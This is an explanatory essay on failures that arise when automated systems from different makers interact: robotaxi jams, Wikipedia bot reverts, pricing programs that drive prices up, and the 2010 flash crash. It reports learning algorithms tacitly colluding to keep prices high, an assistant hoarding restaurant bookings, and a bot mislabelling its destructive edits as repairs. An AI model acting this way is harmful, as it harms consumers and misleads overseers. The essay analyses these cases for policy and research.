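# When autonomous systems from different makers interact badly: trading algorithms, pricing software, driverless cars and LLM agents

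## What it means for separately built systems to fail together

Companies now run automated systems that interact with those of other companies, such as trading programs in the same market, pricing programs on the same shopping site and driverless cars on the same street. These interactions can go badly even when each system works as its maker intended. In October 2026, a video from Austin, Texas, showed three driverless taxis, one each from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, stuck on a narrow street lined with parked cars. The Waymo kept edging forward and the Tesla repeatedly tried to back out of the way, according to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news portal article based on the video and the description by the person who shot it. The article attributes the jam to the lack of a channel through which cars from different companies could agree on who should go first.

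An interaction failure is harm that two or more systems cause by responding to each other, and that none would have caused alone. The harm may be slight, as in Austin, or large, as in the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. It can occur even when nobody breaks a rule. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of simulated markets, summarises work by Bisconti and colleagues that makes this point about groups of AI agents in which each agent follows its own rules.

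Systems can respond to each other only if there is a coupling between them, a channel through which one system's output becomes another's input. The channel can be a price, a position on the road or a message. Couplings that run both ways form a feedback loop, in which a system's action affects other systems and their responses then affect it. The effect of a change depends largely on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies that change.

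Suppose program A shifts its output by *a* units for every unit of change in program B's output, and B shifts by *b* units for every unit of change in A's. A change of size *d* at A then comes back as *abd*, and after *n* trips around the loop it has become (*ab*)ⁿ*d*. The product *ab* is called the loop gain. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 3, the gain is 1.5, and ten trips turn a change of one unit into a change of about 58. If A's maker had tested the program against a less responsive partner, with *b* at 1, the gain would have been 0.5, and ten trips would have shrunk the same change to about a thousandth of its size. A's maker knows *a* and can choose it, but B's maker sets *b* and may change it at any time. Real programs respond less evenly, with delays, thresholds and caps, so the gain tends to vary with the size of the change. Some interaction failures don't involve growth. For example,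 two programs that each wait for the other to move are deadlocked from the start.

LLM agents are the newest systems to which all this applies. In these programs, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions such as sending messages, making purchases or running code. A simple pricing program may read only one number from its rival, but an LLM agent reads text, so almost anything another agent writes can change what it does next, and no one can write down an *a* or a *b* for that effect.

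### One system, one fleet, several makers

Some accidents involving automated systems are faults inside one system rather than interaction failures. Fortune (2026) reported that in a single month in Austin, Tesla's robotaxis ran into a fixed object both head on and in reverse, and also hit trees and poles. Such objects do not respond to the car, so the maker can reproduce these faults with one car and a post. The American broker Knight Capital's loss in 2012 also began as a fault inside one system, when its own software sent out a flood of unintended orders, although many other firms' programs traded against it.

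Copies of one maker's system can also fail together. In December 2025, two Waymo cars touched on a narrow dead-end street in San Francisco and stopped, and a third got stuck behind them, as CarExpert's *Video shows why robotaxis won't be replacing regular drivers anytime soon* describes. The street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*. This was an interaction failure in the full sense, even though all the cars were Waymo's. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu halted at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. A simultaneous stop across a city suggests a problem in something the cars shared, such as a service or a piece of code, much more than a chain of responses from car to car. In both cases,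 a single company holds the code and the records and can send out the correction.

Nobody is in that position when the systems come from different makers. In practice, the categories mix. In November 2026 a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla stuck between itself and another Waymo. Alvarez (2026) reported the incident with photographs in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*. One car was at fault for the wrong turn, but the resulting jam involved three cars from two companies. The distinction still matters for prevention, because a failure between makers is harder to foresee than the other two kinds, for reasons that have little to do with how good any single system is.

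Two AI systems can each follow a sound convention and still fail as a pair, which testing them separately can miss. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. In a small experiment, they took two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and trained one further on American driving conventions, under which traffic pulls over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, under which it pulls to the left. A separate model looked at each traffic scene and described it to both, and each then chose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Testing either specialised model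 against its own country's conventions could not have exposed the clash. The researchers built in the incompatibility on purpose and used models that are now several generations old, so the results don't show how often separately built systems clash on real roads.

Testing every combination is also hard. Twenty makers form 190 pairs, even without counting groups of three, and every software update means testing the affected pairs again. Driverless cars have had years of practice with human drivers, whose oddities their makers know. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, remarked of the Austin video that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. That is a blogger's impression, not a measurement, but it is reasonably consistent with the two driving models.

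After something goes wrong, each maker holds only its own system's records. Waymo's engineers can replay what their car sensed and chose, but they would need Tesla's logs to learn why the Tesla backed up and then came forward again. Systems that learn from experience have a similar difficulty, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. When several systems adapt at once, none can easily identify whose action caused a good or bad result. So a maker may see its product do badly alongside other systems and draw the wrong lesson.

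It can also be unclear who could impose a remedy. Austin could not have set a rule for which robotaxi must reverse on its streets, because Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017. In 2025, state lawmakers told the Department of Motor Vehicles to write further rules, which were due to take effect in May 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Texas therefore has at least a state body with power over all the companies. For LLM agents that meet over the internet, with makers and users in several countries, it is hard to name any body that could have similar power.

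### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. The two driving models are an example, since both were meant to let the ambulance through. The strict definition requires identical preferences over outcomes, which products from separate companies seldom have, but Hammond and colleagues also include cases where the common interest dominates. Two autonomous cars on one road qualify, because a collision would harm both far more than getting slightly ahead would benefit either. The Austin standoff also fits, though there was a slight conflict of interest over which car would lose the seconds it takes to reverse.

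They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with different but not wholly opposed goals where an alternative would have left one agent better off and none worse off. Their most everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but once many assistants do it, the restaurants look full to everybody and nobody can plan an evening, including the diners with assistants.

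Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate where others need them to compete. Suppose the pricing programs of two petrol stations each learn that a price cut only provokes a matching cut, so they leave prices high and drivers pay more. This can happen without either owner intending it, and without the programs exchanging anything beyond the prices on the signs. The ordinary legal idea of collusion therefore fits awkwardly, because it involves a secret understanding between parties. Hammond and colleagues use German petrol stations as their real case.

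Distinguishing miscoordination, conflict and collusion is useful because better technology affects them differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, except where agents must decide in a split second or messages cost too much. Conflict and collusion arise from the agents' goals, so more capable agents may produce worse outcomes. For example, a more capable booking assistant might reserve more tables.

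The three categories do not cover every interaction failure, however. Hammond and colleagues file the 2010 flash crash under two of the seven "risk factors" that make up the other half of their scheme, rather than under any of the three. One is network effects, where a small change in one part of a network shifts the behaviour of the whole. The other is destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to one another set off feedback loops. That classification seems right, because in a loop with a gain above 1, what the programs are designed to do can matter less than how strongly they react.

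### The Wikipedia bots

All of these labels assume that an observer can recognise a failure on sight, but the best-known study of conflict between separately built programs shows how easily an observer can misjudge one. Wikipedia volunteers each write and maintain their own bots, programs that edit articles automatically. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's edit. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while a human reverted other humans 3 times on average. Successive reverts between bots were typically a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. The paper interpreted these exchanges as "sterile fights" and blamed the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate.

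The researchers also provided much of the evidence against a dramatic interpretation of their findings. Bots edit far more than people do, but a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Most of the disagreement came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and the researchers thought it had probably ended in 2013, when Wikipedia began to keep those links in a central database, Wikidata.

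Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, challenged the assumption that a revert between bots is a disagreement. For example, one bot puts a notice on an article when an administrator locks it against editing, and another removes the notice when the lock expires. On a page that administrators lock often, this looks like an endless conflict, but the two bots are doing parts of the same job. The largest case they describe happened after the period covered by the earlier study. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in under three weeks. It was removing old language links that Wikidata had made redundant, and its operator had applied for permission first.

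To find out how typical such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots from seven language editions, covering 2001 to 2016. In articles, the median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days, which suggests maintenance more than conflict. They then classified the reverts by matching the notes bots left with their edits against more than 60 text patterns, and checked random samples by hand. In English articles, 45 per cent of the reverts repaired redirects (pages that forward a reader to another title) and 49 per cent tidied language links. They identified 1.39 per cent of reverts as fights.

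That last figure is better treated as a minimum, because a bot's note records what its programmer meant it to do, and Geiger and Halfaker themselves found a case where the notes were wrong. In July 2016 CyberBot II, which was meant to add archived copies to references with dead links, developed a bug and deleted parts of the references instead, but still labelled these edits as rescues. AnomieBOT, which mended broken references, put the deleted parts back. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most of the reverts would still be maintenance. On the main point, Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger argument, since Tsvetkova and colleagues measured how often bots reverted each other, and that count alone doesn't show whether the reverts did harm.

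Wikipedia is also unusual in keeping a public record of every edit, which the robotaxi companies have no equivalent of. On the English edition, a Bot Approvals Group must approve each bot for a specific task, operators have to answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. When several Wikipedians reported CyberBot II, its developer switched it off, found the bug and fixed it.

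Another conflict went unnoticed for much longer. A bot called Mathbot maintained index pages of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form that gave the article's name twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot, which cleaned up link syntax, shortened them, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. Neither bot had a bug, and the developers had no real disagreement about how the pages should look. The change neither grew nor shrank with each cycle (a loop gain of exactly 1). The cycle continued from April 2010 to October 2012, through 41 reverts, until someone raised it on a discussion page and a developer fixed the code.

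## Pricing software that drives prices up

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen (2011), a biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy, tracked both listings daily and explained the prices in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

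If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is *B*, profnath sets its price at 0.9983*B*, and bordeebook then raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983*B*, or about 1.2684*B*. The loop gain is therefore 1.2684, so the price rises by 27 per cent a round and doubles about every three days. When Eisen's laboratory found the listings, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95. Two rounds take that to $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen saw at the end of the next day. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, 10.78 times the price the laboratory first found. That increase takes ten rounds (ln 10.78 ÷ ln 1.2684). At the same rate, a price of $135 would take about 41 rounds to reach $2.2 million, so the loop had probably run for weeks before anyone noticed.

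Rules of this kind push prices up whenever the product of the two factors is greater than 1. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, bordeebook could have charged at most 0.17 per cent more than profnath without starting a spiral. If the product is below 1, prices fall instead, slowly if each seller undercuts the other by a fraction of a per cent, and at least one seller needs a price floor. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the rise, and a seller can set one without knowing its rival's rule. If profnath's program had capped its price at $150, bordeebook's price would have settled at $190.59.

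Each rule made sense to its owner. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Bordeebook's rule was odder, because it guaranteed that its copy would always cost more. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its much longer record of good customer ratings to attract an order. If so, it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed a margin. Both firms were experienced. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), bordeebook had over 128,000 customer ratings and profnath over 8,000.

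On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The loop remained, and by 23 April the price had risen to $237.19, as Anderson (2011) noted in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. Four daily rounds at the old factors would have raised it to about $349, so either the rounds had slowed or one of the sellers had changed its rule.

The episode did little harm, because nobody had to buy a new copy. Brown and MacKay (2019) remark in a footnote to *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that the prices were not an equilibrium, a state in which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. Someone eventually notices absurd prices, but prices that settle somewhat too high attract much less attention, and people pay them.

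### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed how pricing software could drive prices up without anyone planning it. They simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each firm sets its best price against the other's in a single round, both charge about 1.47. A single company that owned both products would charge about 1.93. In the simulation, a program set each firm's price, choosing among 15 prices that ran from a little below 1.47 to a little above 1.93. The programs started with no knowledge of the market.

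The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms might have charged last time (15 × 15, or 225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge now. Every cell contains an estimate of the profit, present and future, that follows from choosing that price in that situation. After each period the program corrects one cell:

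new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest value in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment) and δ is the weight on the future (0.95). At first the program picks prices at random. Random choices become rarer, and in the end it always picks the price with the highest value in the current row.

Because of the term with δ, a rival's response to a price cut affects the value a program learns for making that cut. Suppose both programs charge 1.78 and A tries a lower price. A earns more in that period, but the cut moves both programs to a different row of their tables. If B's best entry in that row is a low price, A's next profits are poor, and the row gets a low value in A's table. That low value reduces the value in the cell for the original cut. After enough repetitions, the value for cutting falls below the value for staying at 1.78,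 and A stops cutting. B charges the low price because that cell has the highest value in its row of B's table, and B's program contains no instruction to punish a rival.

With two firms, the programs captured on average 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing firms. The share was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival typically lowered its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers lowered δ, the weight given to future profits, to 0.35, later losses mattered much less and the share of extra profit fell to 16 per cent. They concluded that the programs had learned to collude and to punish defectors.

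Later work casts doubt on that explanation, though not on the high prices themselves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the response to a forced price cut. When they forced one program to raise its price instead, the rival still responded with a cut in 960 pairs. This doesn't rule out punishment, because a punishment rule could in principle react to any departure from the usual price. But they also calculated the most profitable reply to each program's final strategy, taking its reactions into account, and found that this reply would have increased profits by 17.5 per cent on average. A one-period cut wasn't profitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a planned series of price changes was, and the programs had never discovered it.

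Calvano and colleagues argued against this mechanical reading. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further in the next period, which they thought would not happen if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. The same drop after a price rise weakens that argument considerably, and the calculation of the best reply weakens it more. The programs seem to have stopped experimenting before they found out what undercutting could earn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the firms never learn the value of undercutting, and describes a dispute over whether to call such outcomes "genuine" or "spurious" collusion. The distinction affects how long the high prices might last, since a rival with a better program could profit from breaking a spurious arrangement.

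High prices can arise without anyone making a mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that two strategies can be in equilibrium and produce prices close to monopoly, even though neither strategy contains an explicit threat.

An obvious objection to all these simulations is that the programs learn too slowly. In one typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before then, that faster learning methods exist, and that firms can train their programs in simulation first. Their own results weaken the last argument. When they paired each finished program with one it had not trained with, the extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but only because the programs went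 on learning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off, programs that had not trained together lost 80 per cent of the price increase. High prices would therefore probably have to develop in the live market when the programs come from different makers, and neither maker could foresee them by testing its own program against a copy.

The simulated market is also far simpler than a real one. When Calvano and colleagues made one firm's costs a quarter of the other's, the programs still kept 71 per cent of the extra profit, and with randomly varying demand they kept 70 to 80 per cent. When a competitor entered and left the market at random, the figure fell below 60 per cent. But the researchers tested each of these changes separately, and they acknowledged that programs of different kinds might find it harder to coordinate. Finer price steps may also matter. With 200 possible prices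 instead of 15 and the same amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the programs raised prices only 23 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

### Fast rules that need no learning

A program can raise prices without learning anything if it reacts quickly to a slower rival. Suppose two shops have goods that cost them nothing, and each sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units a day, where *p* is its own price in dollars and *r* is the other shop's. If both set their prices simultaneously, each does best at $4 and earns $32 a day. Suppose one shop then gets a program that instantly picks its most profitable price whenever the other shop changes its price. That price is $3 plus a quarter of the slower shop's price.

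The slow shop used to sell two more units for every dollar it took off its price. Now the fast shop's program cuts its own price by a quarter as much, so the slow shop gains only 1.75 units. Because cutting gains fewer sales, the slow shop's best price rises to $4.29, and the program responds with $4.07. The slow shop now earns $32.14 and the fast one $33.15, while customers pay more at both. The program passes on only a quarter of any price change, so prices don't spiral, and a check that caught the fly-book loop would not detect this increase.

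If both shops instantly match each other's prices, the result is worse. Neither can be cheaper than the other, so each does best at $6, the price a single owner of both shops would charge. The rule "we match any price" has this effect even though it sounds like fierce competition.

Brown and MacKay found the conditions for this mechanism at five large American online retailers. They collected prices for allergy medicines every hour from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, just after midnight on Sunday. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fastest retailer made 13 per cent more price changes than usual on the same product. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 per cent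 more. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to these data and estimated that prices were 5 per cent higher on average than if all five retailers had set them simultaneously. They measured the reactions and price gaps directly, but the 5 per cent estimate depends on the model. Slow retailers might also charge more for other reasons, such as having customers who rarely compare prices.

Online sellers can pay more for software that reprices faster. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown cited a repricing service that in March 2021 charged $79 a month for hourly updates and $249 for reactions within 90 seconds. Customers of the same service can therefore reprice at different speeds.

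Brown and MacKay's later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), models a firm that changes its prices quickly and sticks to its pricing rule for a long time. In the model, such a firm can push up the prices of a rival that considers only its current profit, even if the rival doesn't know about the pricing program. Whenever the rival tries a lower price, the program quickly cuts the firm's price too, so lower prices appear to the rival to attract few customers. In some cases, buyers end up worse off than if the two firms had colluded.

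### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which have to report their prices publicly. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred this from the prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same title.

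For each station, they looked for sudden shifts in how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

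Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, and their managers may be making other changes at the same time. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help to pay for new technology. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with areas where none did.

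The inference about adoption is the weakest part of the evidence. A new manager or pricing policy could produce the same breaks, and a policy imposed by headquarters would also affect the prediction from brands. The timing of the breaks offers some reassurance, as does the result for stations without competitors, since their margins should also have risen if the brand had simply become better at pricing. The exact sizes of the effects are less reliable than the pattern. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues found the same pattern but different sizes, with a general effect of 9 per cent and an effect of 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted.

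The mechanism is harder to identify. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a rise. Programs that had learned to respond to undercutting and programs that had matched lower prices from the first day would both behave this way.

### What competition law reaches

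Competition law in most countries forbids agreements between competitors, but it rarely forbids high prices themselves, or watching a competitor and reacting. It therefore applies most easily when rivals use the same software, because the supplier can act as the hub of a cartel even if its customers never speak to each other.

RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the main example. Renters accused landlords of using the software to fix rents, and in autumn 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements with dozens of landlords (Law360, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The settlement fund totals $359,925,000, and the landlords agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement site (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). They denied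 wrongdoing, and the court never ruled on whether they had broken the law. A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) warned that the deal might not settle the dispute over algorithmic pricing. Public authorities have brought a separate case in North Carolina, where one landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

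New state laws follow the same logic. New York's 2025 law targets software that performs a coordinating function among landlords. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It forbids using a "common pricing algorithm", defined as one that has at least two users and draws on competitors' data, as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bars anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting its prices. The definition does not cover two shops whose separately built programs read each other's public prices.

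Existing law does little to restrain such programs. Clark and Ershov point out that in most jurisdictions a firm breaks no competition statute by adopting pricing software on its own initiative, even if prices rise as a result. MacKay and Brown add that authorities usually look for a firm that gives up profit now to gain more later, as a cartel member or a predatory price-cutter does. A fast program that sets the most profitable price at every moment does not make that sacrifice. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay (2022) therefore treats the resulting harm as a separate problem from collusion, with its own remedies.

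Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and agencies could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of the firm's market, which they could never do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov propose that authorities flag any program that responds to a rival's price cut in a way that keeps prices high. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a drop in price after a rival's cut was poor evidence of a punishment strategy, and that the high prices arose between particular pairs of programs. An agency would therefore need the programs of all the competitors in a market, in the versions that had been running against each other.

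MacKay and Brown suggest limiting how quickly firms may react, or making them all change prices on the same schedule. A related rule in Germany suggests that restricting price changes does not necessarily lower prices. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations there have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon. Petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre, according to an early study described in *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026), from the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics. The study covers only two weeks on either side of the change, during a war that had disrupted oil prices, so the rule may not have caused the whole increase. The rule also restricts only price rises, so it is weak evidence of what a limit on all price changes would do.

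Clark and Ershov want a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use, because they could not tell from their data whether, in markets where every station used such software, the stations had bought the same product. Authorities could investigate a supplier shared by neighbouring stations as the hub of a cartel, but if each station's program comes from a different maker, drivers may be paying the same inflated price and have nobody to sue.

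## Trading algorithms and flash crashes

Trading programs in financial markets respond to one another within thousandths of a second, so the kind of feedback loop that took weeks between two booksellers can finish in minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes, to lows 9 to 10 per cent below their opening levels. They regained most of the sudden loss within about a quarter of an hour. No news explained either the fall or the recovery. The fall temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in value, according to *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025).

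The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. All trading in it goes through an electronic order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which lists offers to buy and sell by price. Traders in a hurry accept the best offer on the other side, while others add their own offer and wait. The exchange's computer fills the best-priced offers first and, at equal prices, the oldest. Suppose the book contains offers to buy 500 contracts at each price step of a quarter of an index point. About 500 was usual at the best price that week. A sale of 1,800 contracts then uses up three steps and part of a fourth. With only 50 contracts at each step, the same sale uses up 36 steps, and the price drops by nine points, or about 0.8 per cent. Liquidity is the market's capacity to absorb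 sales without a large price change.

Much of that capacity comes from market makers, because long-term buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment. A market maker keeps open offers both to buy and to sell, buys from whoever wants to sell, and resells the contracts a little later at a slightly higher price. It loses money if the price falls while it holds them, so it limits how many it holds. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs do something similar but trade far more often and hold positions only briefly. Neither group was obliged to keep trading in the E-mini.

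### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators investigated the crash together: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Most later accounts rely on their findings, published that September and included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy in the E-mini's order book had shrunk by more than half since the morning.

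At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company owned shares and wanted protection against a further fall. It set the program to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had traded partly by hand and used programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

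For several minutes, buyers absorbed the selling. High-frequency traders, market makers and investors who wanted to keep the contracts all bought some. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between nearly identical assets. They bought E-mini contracts in Chicago while selling either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds all of those shares. Their trades shifted selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

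The high-frequency traders soon accumulated about 3,300 contracts, near the most they were willing to hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the fund's program for the remaining buyers. The E-mini fell by about 3 per cent in those minutes, and arbitrage pulled SPY down by the same amount, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the findings.

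High-frequency traders then increasingly traded with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect, because the same contracts passed rapidly back and forth between firms. By 2:45:28 the order book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to rise.

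Individual shares fell most sharply while the futures were already recovering. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved past a set limit, so that staff could check for faulty data or errors. The sudden fall triggered many of these pauses at about the same time. Some firms stopped trading altogether, while others offered worse prices or went back to trading a few shares by hand. Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders in-house sent them to the exchanges instead, where hardly any buyers were left. Many of these orders came from standing instructions to sell once a share fell to a given price, so the fall produced more selling.

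An order to sell at the best available price is filled however low that price is. Market makers in shares had to quote prices at all times, and some met this duty with placeholder quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the real offers had gone, these were the best prices left. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, and one trade in Apple was at almost $100,000 a share.

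Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Any cutoff would have been arbitrary, and under this one an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to accept the loss.

### How trading volume sped up the sale

The fund's program used trading volume as its only guide to how much the market could absorb. Volume is a poor guide when traders pass the same contracts around. In a hypothetical example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If trading among high-frequency firms then raised the volume to 60,000, the program would sell 5,400, even though no new buyers had arrived.

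The loop gain depends on how often each contract changes hands. Let *N* be the number of contracts that would trade each minute without the fund's sale, and let *k* be the number of trades that each contract sold by the fund goes through before it reaches someone who keeps it. If total volume in one minute is *V*, the program sells 0.09*V* contracts in the next, and the volume in that minute is:

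next volume = *N* + 0.09*k* × *V*

The gain is therefore 0.09*k*, and as long as it is below 1, volume settles at *N* ÷ (1 − 0.09*k*). If *N* is 18,200 and each contract trades once, volume settles at 20,000 and the fund sells 1,800 contracts a minute. If each contract trades about 7.7 times, volume settles at about 60,000 and the fund sells 5,400 a minute, three times as many, even though the gain is only about 0.7. Selling would accelerate without limit only if each contract changed hands more than eleven times.

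*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published the day after the regulators' findings, treated this loop as the cause of the crash. Kyle, an economist who studied the trading records for the CFTC, was more cautious. In his lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, he argued that the hot-potato trading made the fund's program sell faster and "probably" increased its temporary effect on the price.

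The timing of the sale supports the cautious version. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen and a half minutes before the pause, or about 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six or seven minutes, at around 6,000 a minute, while the price was rising. The program sped up towards the end of the earlier period, but it evidently sold at its fastest, or close to it, during the recovery. A high rate of selling therefore can't explain the crash by itself. Buyers were also scarcer before the pause. At 5,400 contracts a minute, the program could have used up the last 1,050 offers to buy in about twelve seconds. After the pause, buyers absorbed more than 5,400 contracts a minute and still bid the price up.

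### Who or what caused it

The regulators' staff blamed the combination of a nervous market, thin liquidity and a very large sale executed without regard to price. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Much of the later debate has been about whether the sale triggered the crash.

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, defended its customer, calling the fund's orders legitimate and consistent with normal practice. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. The fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half its contracts while the market was rallying.

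The figure of 5 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. A program that aims for 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume trades less than 9 per cent of the current minute's volume whenever volume is rising. If volume grows by 80 per cent from one minute to the next, the program's share of the new minute is 5 per cent even if it follows its rule exactly. A share of total volume also counts a contract that a high-frequency trader sells and buys back a second later the same as one that the fund sells for good, though only the fund's contract needs a buyer who will hold it.

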